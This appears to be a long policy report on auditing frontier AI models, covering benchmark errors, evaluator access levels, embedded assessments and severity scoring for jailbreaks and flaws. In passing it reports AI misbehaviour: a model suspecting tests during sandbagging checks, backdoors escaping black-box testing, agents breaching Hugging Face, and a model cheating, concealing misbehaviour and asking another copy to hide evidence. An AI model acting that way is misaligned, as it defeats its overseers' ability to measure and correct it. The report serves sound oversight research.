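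Models can distort results in the other direction by performing badly on purpose. Apollo Research looked for this in GPT-5.5 by making it believe that high scores might delay its release or lead the developer to remove some of its knowledge. The model still answered correctly. But in 52 per cent of these cases, its written reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it suspected a test of its behaviour, compared with none of the control cases. This suspicion makes the correct answers less reassuring.

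The auditor also has to keep the answers out of the model's reach. Private tasks lower the risk that the model learned the answers in training, and cutting off unnecessary internet access stops it from looking them up. In July 2026, NIST opened a programme that tests models that developers volunteer, using data those developers have never seen. ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* (2026) reports that every model gets the same data and metrics, and that NIST will publish the results. The first three tasks only involve analysing images, but the same arrangement could suit a secret set of simulated networks.

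Finally, the report needs enough detail for another team to repeat the work. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a Canadian government publication, recommends being as open as possible, except about material that could help an attacker or spoil the test, such as questions about biological weapons. For Model A, the auditor could publish the number of networks, how it graded their defences, the harness, the budget, the number of attempts and the margin of error. It could give the network designs to the next auditor under seal.

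### Correcting and retiring broken tests

Even widely used benchmarks can contain serious errors. SWE-bench Verified measures whether a model can repair faults in real software. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of its problems that models often failed to solve. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, at least 59.4 per cent of these (about 82 problems, or roughly one in six in the benchmark) had test cases that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, and concluded that the benchmark no longer measured coding ability properly. Epoch AI, a research organisation, rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September.

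Epoch's own mathematics benchmark had similar trouble. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (Epoch AI, June 2026) describes an update that dealt with errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems. The hardest tier shrank from 50 problems to 43. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on the corrected tier in September, and Epoch then declared the tier saturated, meaning it could no longer distinguish between the best models.

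Both cases show how much damage a certificate could do if it were tied to a test that couldn't be changed. A law that required a minimum score on the original SWE-bench Verified would have penalised correct answers and rewarded memorisation. A standard therefore needs version numbers, a public way to report errors, a deadline for dealing with them, and someone with the authority to retire a test.

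The errors an auditor finds depend on which tasks it examines. OpenAI audited problems that models tended to fail, which is the best way to find tests that reject good answers but a poor way to find tests that accept bad ones. Corrections from such an audit mostly raise scores. In a test of dangerous abilities, a developer would have more reason to challenge the model's successes, and its corrections would lower the score. An independent body should check a random sample of both successes and failures.

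Suppose five of the forty networks Model A was tested on had a faulty server that made them impossible to enter. The correct result would be three out of thirty-five, and the certifier would need to correct every earlier score on the same test. METR did something similar when it expanded its set of tasks and moved to new testing software. It reported the change and retested models with the new setup, so that readers would not mistake the effects of a new measuring method for progress by the models.

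Standards bodies should take particular care when retiring a saturated safety test. If Model A and its rivals all broke into every network in a test, the test would no longer show which was the best hacker, but it would still show that all of them were dangerous. The standards body should then add harder networks and leave the old result on the record.

### Fixed tests and the auditor's judgement

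A standard could prescribe every task, harness and budget, or it could set out principles and leave the auditor to choose the tests. Fixed tests make results easier to compare. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* points out that developers currently test their models with different tools and numbers of attempts, so their published scores often aren't comparable. Fixed tests also make it harder for developers to shop for an auditor whose methods give a flattering result.

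Developers can prepare for these tests. A developer that knew the forty networks could train Model A to behave harmlessly on similar ones, and the score would improve more than the model's safety did. Corporate Compliance Insights reports that a NIST draft on AI evaluation warns about this problem, usually known as Goodhart's law, in which a measure may stop being a good one once people aim for it.

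Fixed tests also become outdated quickly. The best score on ARC-AGI-3 was below 1 per cent when the test came out in March 2026, and Astra reached 62.7 per cent on the standard harness less than six months later. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, the best score rose from about 5 per cent in July 2025 to 97.6 per cent in September 2026, though the later score was on a corrected set of problems. NIST collected comments on the outline of its international testing standard until September 2025. If all goes well, a draft will then go through two committees. That process is too slow to keep a list of tests up to date.

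Giving auditors more discretion helps keep tests from being gamed or becoming outdated, since a developer can't rehearse for a test that the auditor hasn't designed yet. But it also makes it easier for the developer to dispute a bad result by arguing that another competent auditor would have tested something else. Discretion also requires more skill. The Network admits that it doesn't yet know which of its practices an evaluator with little money should put first. According to UK AISI, France's AI evaluation institute suggests starting from the decision that the test will inform and asking which results would change it. This is useful advice, although a developer and a hospital may well want the test to inform different decisions.

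A mixed system looks better than either extreme. The slow international standard would set lasting duties, such as defining the tested ability in advance, separating practice tasks from final ones, checking the grader and reporting the harness. A smaller technical body would maintain a common set of tests and replace part of it several times a year. Each auditor would add its own tests and explain why it chose them. Model A, for example, could be tested on the forty common networks and ten that only the auditor has seen, with separate scores for the two groups. If the groups were equally difficult but the model looked much safer on the common networks, the auditor would have good reason to suspect that the developer had trained for the test.

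### What part developers should play

AI developers have useful knowledge to contribute to evaluation standards, just as manufacturers help to write the standard for electric kettles. They know which settings bring out a model's best performance, and they have enough test records to notice when a task is broken, as OpenAI did with SWE-bench Verified. CAISI drew on its work with leading American AI organisations when it wrote NIST AI 800-2. OpenAI's playbook also calls for measures that a company trying to hide danger would probably avoid, such as using the strongest plausible harness and including a warning wherever a larger budget might raise the score. Standards written without developers' help would probably contain more technical mistakes.

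The danger is that the same companies can influence many parts of the process. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025) asked NIST to add separate guidance on advanced general-purpose models and referred it to four of the Forum's own reports on the subject. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* lists the company's roles in SC 42 and a NIST-led consortium, and says that it helped found the Frontier Model Forum. OpenAI also helped found the Appia Foundation, which plans to turn international standards into practical criteria that outside assessors can check. None of this is improper, and OpenAI discloses it, but one company could help write the standard, help write the criteria for interpreting it, and then submit a model for assessment against both.

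*Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* suggests that developers could agree among themselves on shared methods for public benchmarks until independent bodies are ready. This would make scores more comparable fairly soon, but it would be a poor basis for certifying safety because every company involved would benefit from an easy test. The essay's longer-term idea is for outside organisations to run one company's private tests on its rivals' models without revealing the questions. This is better because it would make use of competing developers' incentive to find each other's weaknesses.

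Kalkar and colleagues would divide the work between several bodies. A standards body would set minimum requirements and approve testing methods, research institutions would check whether the methods work, and an oversight body would review the evaluators. Kalkar and colleagues belong to organisations in the evaluation field, which would gain business from such a system, but dividing the work makes it harder for a company to influence all of it. Simpler safeguards are also possible. Developers could propose text and give evidence but hold only a small minority of the votes. They could help write the rules for a test without seeing the final tasks. The standards body could publish every comment it receives and explain any changes it makes in response.

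Comments on draft standards are not published consistently. Submissions on NIST's international testing draft become part of the public record. CAISI did not plan to publish the feedback on NIST AI 800-2, though it warned that the emails might become public anyway. Some contributors released their own comments, including the Princeton researchers and the civil rights groups behind the *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026). Outsiders therefore know what these critics wanted but can't easily find out which changes developers requested.

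Governments have interests as well. In February 2026, NIST (2026) stated that CAISI would "advocate for U.S. interests" in the Network, and most of the leading developers are based in the United States. For now, the Network may still be the best body to maintain a common set of tests, since no developer is a member and no single country controls it. It would need funding and a rule that lets it retire a test even if one member objects.

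Excluding developers from the vote will not by itself bring in different views. Kalkar and colleagues report a concern from the Center for Democracy and Technology that many evaluators share friends, professional circles and ideas about AI risk with developers' staff. A committee of such people could agree in good faith on a thorough hacking test and overlook the need for one on discrimination. Some committee seats should therefore go to people who know the places where the models will be used, such as hospital safety officers, disability advocates and the security staff of ordinary companies.

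## Getting access to the evidence

Suppose the auditor of Model A, the invented frontier model, has built forty good simulated networks for the model to attack, but can only use the version on sale. A filter may block an attack before the model has tried anything, and a cap on requests may allow too few attempts for a reliable score. To find out what the model can do, the auditor needs access and information that only the developer can supply. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, report that outside evaluators often get limited access to the model, information they can't verify, and days instead of weeks to do the work.

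### What each kind of access adds

An auditor with query access, also called black-box access, can send requests to the model and read its answers but can't look inside it. The developer can make this access much more useful by switching off the filters and supplying a "helpful-only" version, a copy that hasn't been trained to refuse requests. Suppose a model is tested on forty networks, breaks into three and refuses to attack fifteen. The refusals would count as failures, even though the model might have been able to enter some of those fifteen networks. Testing the helpful-only version would show how many it could enter.

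Auditors also benefit from reading the model's reasoning, the text it writes while working towards an answer. If a model found an unsecured way into a network but then wrote that it should stop, the auditor would know that it hadn't failed to break in for lack of skill. But a model may not write down everything that affects its answer, so innocent-looking reasoning is weaker evidence of good behaviour than suspicious reasoning is of bad behaviour.

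Some evaluators also get checkpoints saved before training ends. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, OpenAI said it had given outside testers early checkpoints of its o3 model along with the final release candidates.

Even with generous query access, testers can't try every possible request. Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that query access is not enough for a rigorous assessment. Charnock and colleagues report that this earlier work found black-box methods unreliable for detecting jailbreaks (requests worded to get around refusals) and backdoors (hidden behaviours that a particular trigger sets off). If Model A attacked real companies only when its instructions mentioned a certain date, testers could work for months without typing that date. Stephen Casper also co-wrote the 2026 paper by Charnock and colleagues, so the two works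 aren't independent, but the difficulty of searching by trial and error is hard to dispute.

Grey-box access lets the auditor see some of the model's internal workings, such as the log-probability of each token, which shows how likely the model was to write that piece of text. Suppose a model gives a particular forbidden one-word answer once in 10,000 attempts. An auditor who asks the question 1,000 times has about a 90 per cent chance of never seeing that answer (0.9999^1000 ≈ 0.905). With log-probabilities, the auditor could read the answer's probability from a single attempt. Long answers are harder to assess this way because the model could word the same dangerous instructions in many ways.

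Grey-box access can also let auditors fine-tune the model on their own examples, which gives a better estimate of the worst case. If a small amount of extra training raised Model A's score from three networks to twenty, the first test probably missed much of what the model could do. This matters most for models that customers can fine-tune themselves, because an attacker could do the same.

White-box access lets an auditor inspect the whole model, including reading and changing its activations, which are the numbers it computes while processing a request. The auditor can also use gradients, which show how a small change in one number would affect the result. These tools let an auditor search for a harmful behaviour directly instead of guessing which words might trigger it. Researchers have also used activations to look for internal patterns associated with lying or honesty, but an auditor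 who relied on such a pattern would still have to show that it works on the model being audited.

Auditors also make mistakes because they don't know enough about the company. If the developer's own hacking tests gave a much worse result than the auditor's, one team probably made an error, but the auditor can only look for it after seeing both results. Developers sometimes offer a formal statement, called an attestation, instead of their results. OpenAI once gave METR an attestation that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. That is better than nothing, but with full test transcripts the auditor could check whether the company had reported only the tests it ran with safeguards on. The auditor can use the model's standing instructions to tell whether it failed because it was following a rule or because it lacked the ability. Training records can show how much hacking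 material the model learned from, which helps the auditor decide what to test hardest.

Interviews with employees matter because auditors can request only the records they know exist. Employees "help you find your blind spots," Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said in a report carried by Boise State Public Radio. An engineer might mention a failed test that nobody wrote up, or explain that an alarming log came from a harmless experiment.

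### Three levels of access

Charnock and colleagues combine access to the model with information about it in three levels:

| Level | Access to the model | Information about it | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: queries and answers, possibly with reasoning visible and filters off | Minimal, such as standing instructions, available tools and a list of safeguards | A minor update, or a new model that poses low systemic risk |
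| AL2 | Grey-box: log-probabilities, some activations and fine-tuning | Substantial, such as test methods and how well the filters perform | A significant jump in ability |
| AL3 | White-box: full activations and gradients, and fine-tuning towards any goal the evaluator sets | Comprehensive, such as full internal test reports and details of the training data | A step change in ability, or a release decision that depends on the result |

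These access levels describe what the evaluator received. They are separate from the AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that Brundage and colleagues propose, which measure how much confidence the conclusion deserves. An auditor with AL3 access who ran a few careless tests would still produce a weak conclusion.

Europe's Code of Practice requires "appropriate" access for outside evaluators. The paper matches its own three levels of access to the Code's terms "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" processes. This is the paper's interpretation, and it warns that the standards may change. A developer will prefer to call its update minor, so the evaluator or a regulator should have a say in which level applies.

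The paper treats time separately from the three levels because a week of white-box access may be less useful than two months of queries. In one to three weeks, evaluators can often find only the obvious problems, and they rarely have time to design a new test or repeat one that failed. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most model evaluations, but Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. During a long evaluation, however, the developer may change the model. Evaluators can deal with this by repeating the most important tests on the final version, provided the developer agrees in advance to leave time for it.

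### Why evaluators want to work inside the company

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes outside assessments as evaluations that confirm the company's safety claims or add evidence to them. Evaluators did much of this work on finished models shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final checkpoint could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on how a company runs its models, such as whether it monitors them everywhere they operate. Testers could have complete access to a model's parameters and still not learn that its developer ignored warnings. Apollo Research has an interest in this argument because it hopes to do more embedded work, but the incident is strong evidence for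 the argument.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published in September 2026 by GovAI, an AI governance research centre, adds that assessors working on a developer's premises can see more under tighter security than assessors elsewhere. It recommends that developers start now with three subjects: how they monitor the agents they use internally, what those agents have permission to do, and whether their models are aligned (act as their developers intend). It also recommends that the assessments run continuously and that assessors publish detailed reports at least every quarter.

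### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November 2026. According to ITPro, OpenAI said the assessors would get some of the same resources as its own researchers, depending on what each evaluation needs. They differ a good deal in what they will do:

| Assessor | What it will examine | What OpenAI will provide |
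|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | At first, selected public and unreleased models, checkpoints, relevant training data, test results and records of changes to training |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far (the stage of training in which a grader scores the model's attempts) | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run |
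| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests capture deception, manipulation and similar behaviour | A handful of models with their raw reasoning, selected internal tests, many transcripts and safety case documents |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | "Deep access" to internal models and systems |

Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week visit starting in early December and a broader assessment intended for early 2027. Transluce expects to study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally.

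Goodfire's role is the furthest from an audit. It studies the internal workings of models, and its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some of them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks a lot like contract work. The Frontier Model Forum's term for it would be "supplementation". The work may make OpenAI's models safer, but it should not count as an independent opinion.

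OpenAI has considerable influence over who assesses it and which employees they can interview. It must approve each member of Transluce's team, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. A developer has good reason to keep a rival's employee away from its source code, but the same power could exclude a well-informed critic. OpenAI also selects the staff whom Apollo Research can interview, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). If anyone else at the company approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive, Boise State Public Radio reports. This might well deter employees from reporting a problem quietly.

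Assessors also have difficulty publishing what staff tell them. In statements quoted by Mowshowitz, Apollo Research says that it can use information from a conversation with staff only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose similar terms applied to the developer of Model A, and an engineer told the auditor that the company had repeated a hacking test until the score looked acceptable. The auditor could look for the discarded runs in the logs and publish what it found. If the logs were missing and the developer refused to attest to the engineer's account, the auditor could report the refusal and explain how it limited the conclusions. Readers would then know that an issue was unresolved, but they might not know what it was.

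Apollo Research will publish two reports, covering its methods, its conclusions and the questions it couldn't assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but it may not request a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may then explain how the removals affect the conclusions.

Transluce controls the text of its report, with two restrictions. OpenAI sees the report in advance and can ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The second restriction is more serious, because the agents that breached Hugging Face were also running internally. If Transluce found that an internal model was more deceptive than any model on the market, the public wouldn't learn of it from the report. The full version will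 go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Transluce can take disputes about access or redactions to that committee.

Transluce will say publicly which additional access it requested, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. This is probably the most valuable term for readers, because a company may hesitate to withhold a document if it knows the refusal will appear in the report.

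### The promise of employee-like access

In September, Sam Altman promised that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems. Transluce says its own access is not comparable to this. METR wrote in its October proposal that outside researchers would ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be narrower in scope than METR had proposed.

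According to Boise State Public Radio, Von Arx said only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and none could read Slack, OpenAI's internal messaging system. Messages are useful evidence because people write them before they know an auditor will ask. Mother Jones argues that a truly independent investigation would not give OpenAI the final say on much of what assessors examine. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the terms that Transluce published support much of the criticism.

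In a statement to NPR carried by Boise State Public Radio, OpenAI pointed to the lack of standards for embedded evaluations and said it expected to deepen the relationships over time. It said assessors could ask to speak to people not on the approved list and had a way to get official statements about things they learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

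The assessors in OpenAI's programme will see material that outsiders rarely see, and no law forced OpenAI to admit them. But OpenAI presented the programme as support for its commitments under the White House Accord, which are weaker than what Altman had promised. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and hopes it will lead to fuller access, but he notes that the announcement didn't mention the September pledge and reads the omission as a possible retreat from it.

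"Employee-like" is also a poor measure of access, because employees of the same company may have very different permissions. A more useful test is whether an assessor can follow an unexpected lead without first asking the developer. METR comes closest to having this freedom, since it will set its own priorities within the training run and access that OpenAI has agreed to.

Anthropic has made the same promise, so the same details matter in reports by the METR team working there, especially who chose the interviewees, what Anthropic removed, and whether the team could publish findings about models that never go on sale.

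### Six days to investigate Hugging Face

Earlier in 2026, after its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI had let two METR staff and a researcher from another nonprofit, Redwood Research, investigate. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI first gave them two days on site, then invited them back twice, for a total of six days.

Three people could not read all the records in that time, so they relied heavily on AI agents for the analysis. Their report acknowledged that the agents had much worse judgement and reliability than human researchers. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident, "really hard to understand" or missing key details. This should lower confidence in any claim that a certain behaviour never occurred, because the researchers would not know to check a passage that every agent had overlooked. They could easily check a striking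 passage once an agent had found it.

The investigators may also have seen data from too short a period. A letter released by Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) cites a New York Times report that OpenAI dictated the terms and provided data on only one week of the agents' operation. Other researchers later found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website, where agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's had communicated for weeks. The letter is a politician's challenge to the company and relies on press reports. If its dates are correct, however, some of the relevant activity fell outside the records the investigators received, and better analysis of those records would not have been enough.

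An auditor with too many logs to read will have to use AI to screen them, but can measure how much the AI misses. Suppose a developer hands over 100,000 transcripts and the auditor's software marks nearly all of them as harmless. The auditor could read 300 of these, chosen at random. If none contained a problem, the auditor could be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent of all the transcripts marked harmless contained one. That could still leave almost 1,000 bad transcripts, so an auditor looking for a rare but catastrophic behaviour would need a much larger sample or a more targeted search.

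METR and Redwood also carried out a pilot review of OpenAI's monitoring from 21 July to 11 August. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that each sent one researcher, and that OpenAI gave them access to internal code, documents and some technical staff. The public received a broad summary of the 61-page report given to OpenAI. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators could not independently disclose that it had done so. Apollo Research and Transluce have better terms on this point, since both can tell readers when redactions affect their conclusions. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the repairs, so an audit contract should include a return visit to check them.

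### Protecting secrets without weakening the audit

Developers have real reasons to be cautious about giving evaluators access. AI companies worry that evaluators could take proprietary information to rivals, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times. An honest evaluator could do this unintentionally by remembering a good idea from one company while working at the next. Charnock and colleagues add that log-probabilities can reveal a model's size and design, and that leaked notes on how to get around filters would help criminals. They consider leaks unlikely and think developers can manage the risk with methods already common in other industries.

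The simplest method is to keep the evidence on the developer's premises. In the summer pilot, OpenAI escorted the two researchers on site and gave them devices that never left the building. Other industries use document review rooms in the same way. Escorts protect secrets well but could make staff reluctant to speak openly, so auditors should be able to interview staff privately.

A developer can also let auditors study a model's internals through an API. An auditor could ask for the activations that a request produces without holding a copy of the parameters. Accounts that expire, and permissions limited to what each person needs, reduce the harm if somebody steals a password. The developer's log of every file the auditor opens would help trace a leak, but it would also show the developer which problem the auditor was pursuing. An independent custodian could hold the log instead and release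 it only after a suspected breach.

A secure enclave is a sealed part of a computer that runs agreed software on data that outsiders can't see. The developer could load its model into one and the auditor could load private test questions, and only the score would come out. Charnock and colleagues say enclaves still require all parties to be online at the same time. They think such tools need to become easier to operate and more efficient for large computations before developers can rely on them at scale. An enclave also can't replace an interview or show that the developer loaded the right model.

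Tiered reports protect secrets once an audit is finished. The public version can leave out attack methods and design details, while a small group with security clearance reads the full report. In OpenAI's summer pilot, the company received the full report, and Transluce's full report will go to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. If an audit is used for certification, the certifier should also receive the full report, since it will be vouching for the result to people who have seen only the public version.

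### A checklist for the contract

GovAI identifies seven design questions for embedded assessments: scope, information gathering, duration, timing, terms of engagement, disclosure and escalation. The terms below apply these questions to the invented Model A, with some additions from the cases above.

| Term | What the contract for Model A could say |
|---|---|
| Scope | The auditor may examine every model that can affect the claim, including models used only inside the company |
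| Model access | The developer provides the version on sale, a helpful-only version, earlier checkpoints, raw reasoning and fine-tuning, with access to internals through an API |
| Records | The auditor chooses which logs, tests and documents to sample, and the dates they cover |
| Duration and timing | The auditor gets at least 20 business days for model tests and longer for the company review, with time to repeat the main tests on the final version |
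| Auditor's staff | The developer may reject a person only for a written reason concerning security or a conflict of interest |
| Interviews | The auditor chooses whom to interview, without a manager present, and employees may approach the auditor in confidence |
| Analysis by AI | The auditor reports how much it delegated to AI and how it checked the results |
| Security | The developer supplies the devices and workspace, while an independent custodian keeps the access log |
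| Redactions | The developer may remove secrets and dangerous details but not unfavourable conclusions, and the auditor may disclose each removal and its effect |
| Refusals | The auditor may publish a list of what it asked for and didn't get |
| Disputes | An independent person decides within ten business days |
| Follow-up | The auditor returns to check any repairs that the developer claims to have made |

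A developer may refuse some of these terms while access remains voluntary. If an auditor has to compromise, the last term it should give up is the right to publish which requests for evidence the developer refused. That information lets readers judge how much the missing evidence weakens the opinion, and an audit based on a few selected documents could otherwise look the same as a thorough one.

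## Grading findings so that others get the same result

Suppose the auditor of Model A, the hypothetical frontier model, gets good access and finds thirty problems. A few may be serious enough to block the certificate until the developer fixes them, while others can wait. The auditor needs a severity metric, a rule for grading each finding by how much harm it could do and how urgently the developer must act. If another competent auditor would grade the same findings differently, the developer's chance of a certificate depends on which auditor it gets.

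### What makes a finding severe

Extent of harm is how badly a single incident could hurt its victims. Likelihood is how often such an incident will probably happen, and ease of exploitation is how little skill, time and money an attacker would need to cause one. The number exposed is how many people or organisations could suffer. Reversibility is whether anyone can undo the damage. A company can restore deleted files from a backup, but nobody can recall medical records that thieves have published.

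These judgements overlap, so a careless rater can count the same thing twice. For example, an easy attack will attract more attackers, so its ease also makes it more likely. When a model does harm without an attacker, such as by deleting the wrong files, ease of exploitation does not apply, and the auditor should measure how often the model does it. Raters should write down each judgement before combining them, so that a reader who disagrees with one can work out what the grade would have been.

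Ease of exploitation is perhaps the simplest factor to quantify. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research group FAR.AI, estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Two of them could be jailbroken for under $300. For the other two, the testers found no universal jailbreak below an estimated $14,000. Auditors can compare dollar figures more easily than phrases like "moderately difficult", although a more skilled attacker might find a cheaper method than the testers did.

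### Severity is separate from capability

Developers already sort models by how dangerous their capabilities are. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies with published safety policies. Many of these policies set capability thresholds, the levels at which the company promises stronger protections. A capability level describes the whole model, whereas a severity grade describes one problem with it. A very capable model with working safeguards may therefore have no serious open findings, while a weaker model has several.

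A certifier who recorded only a model's capability level would leave out misbehaviour like that described in METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR did not believe that the model met OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement, but it noted that the model cheated and concealed misbehaviour. It also noted that incidents OpenAI reported included attempts to get another copy of the model to hide evidence.

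### Scoring software flaws

Security teams have long graded flaws in ordinary software with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). The nonprofit FIRST owns CVSS and provides a formula that turns a rater's judgements into a base score from 0 to 10. The rater judges how an attacker reaches the system, how complex the attack is, what permissions it needs and whether a user has to do something, such as click a link. The rater also judges the damage to the system's confidentiality, integrity and availability.

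For a flaw that affects only the system under attack, version 3.1 of CVSS works like this:

- Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)]
- Exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI
- Base score = impact + exploitability, rounded up to one decimal place, with a maximum of 10

If an attacker can use a flaw over a network, without permissions or help from a user, to take complete control, then confidentiality, integrity and availability (C, I and A) are each 0.56, which gives an impact of 5.87. Attack vector, privileges required and user interaction (AV, PR and UI) are each 0.85. If the rater judges attack complexity (AC) to be low, AC is 0.77, exploitability is 3.89 and the flaw scores 9.8, or "Critical". If the rater judges it to be high, AC is 0.44, exploitability is 2.22 and the flaw scores 8.1, or "High".

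FIRST defines an attack as low complexity if the attacker can expect to repeat it successfully, and as high complexity if success depends on conditions beyond the attacker's control. This distinction is hard to apply to AI models because their answers vary. If a jailbreak works on Model A once in ten attempts, one rater could call the complexity high because the attacker can't succeed at will, while another could call it low because software can make a hundred attempts for a few dollars. Both readings are defensible, but the resulting scores would fall in different bands.

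The CVSS score also leaves out the number of customers, the money at stake and any threat to life. FIRST advises organisations to consider these separately when they decide what to fix first.

### Adapting the scores to AI agents

OWASP, a nonprofit foundation for software security, published version 0.8 of a scoring system for AI agents in March 2026. The system, AIVSS, starts with a score from the newer CVSS 4.0 and raises it according to ten characteristics of the agent, including how far it can act without approval, what tools it has and how long it remembers things. The rater gives each characteristic 0, 0.5 or 1. The formulas are:

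- Uplift = (10 − CVSS score) × (sum of the ten characteristics ÷ 10) × threat multiplier
- AIVSS = (CVSS score + uplift) × mitigation factor

The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers are already using the flaw, 0.97 if somebody has shown how to use it, and 0.5 if the attack is only theoretical. Suppose a flaw scores 8.0 on CVSS, the ten characteristics add up to 7, and somebody has shown how to use it. The uplift is 2 × 0.7 × 0.97, or about 1.4, which brings the total to 9.4. The rater then multiplies the total by 1 for weak protections, 0.83 for partial ones or 0.67 for strong ones. The same flaw therefore scores 9.4 ("Critical"), 7.8 ("High") or 6.3 ("Medium"), depending on one judgement about the protections.

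OWASP tells users to assume weak protections unless they can demonstrate better ones, and acknowledges that the 0.67 is provisional. It also warns against averaging scores or reading much into decimals, because the step from 5 to 6 doesn't represent the same increase in harm as the step from 9 to 10. The larger problem for a frontier model audit is that an AIVSS score has to start from a software flaw. If Model A gives a customer working instructions for a nerve agent, there is no software flaw of the kind CVSS was designed to score.

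### Grading answers and jailbreaks

MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, grades the answers themselves. Its AILuminate benchmark prompts a system about twelve kinds of hazard, from violent crime to bad medical advice, and counts the answers that break its rules. A system is "Good" if it gives between half and one and a half times as many rule-breaking answers as a reference system, and "Poor" if it gives more than three times as many. It is "Excellent" if less than 0.1 per cent of its answers break the rules, regardless of how the reference system does.

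MLCommons explains that the reference system combines the results of the two best performers among freely downloadable models with fewer than 15 billion parameters. A grade of "Good" is therefore a comparison with other products, and a new reference system could change an unchanged model's grade. AIwire's *Shining a Light on AI Risks* (2024) reports that the first version tested only single exchanges in English, so it could miss harm that develops over a long conversation. The grade also describes a rate across many prompts, so an auditor can't use it to say how serious a particular answer is.

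A dispute in June 2026 showed why jailbreaks need a scale of their own. According to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), by the American security think tank CNAS, US officials received reports that researchers at Amazon and other companies had jailbroken Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 within days of its release. The Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using the model, and Anthropic then withdrew it from the public entirely. There was no agreed way to judge whether the jailbreak was bad enough to justify these measures.

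After the model returned, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Raters score how far a jailbreak takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily attackers can find it. The total sets a minimum level, which raters can raise, for example if the developer has no quick fix.

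Anthropic illustrates the first judgement with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that let a model find Log4Shell in December 2021 would have been severe, assuming no other tool could find it then. A jailbreak that finds it today scores zero, because every security scanner already detects it. This is sensible for a single old flaw, but if most models on the market would readily help with ransomware, a jailbreak that got the same help from Model A would also score zero, however many hospitals the ransomware harmed. The scale also covers only hacking. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic is developing it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, several of which sell models that the scale would grade.

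0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, from a programme that rewards people who find weaknesses in AI models, uses different weights. Forty per cent of its score depends on how many vendors and models the jailbreak affects, 30 per cent on how many subjects it works for, and 30 per cent on how dangerous the output is. Suppose 0DIN tested a jailbreak on one model from each of five vendors and it worked only on Model A. It would score 6.8 out of 10 even if it worked for every subject and produced the most dangerous output possible. That score would understate the problem for someone deciding whether to certify Model A, though it may be the right way to rank jailbreaks across the industry.

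### Aviation grades the harm before the probability

Aircraft engineers take a different approach. They first decide how bad a failure would be, and that decision sets how rare it has to be. European guidance for large passenger aircraft uses these limits:

| Class | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew or slightly less margin for safety | 1 in 1,000 |
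| Major | Much less margin for safety, with possible injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a small number of people aboard | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion |

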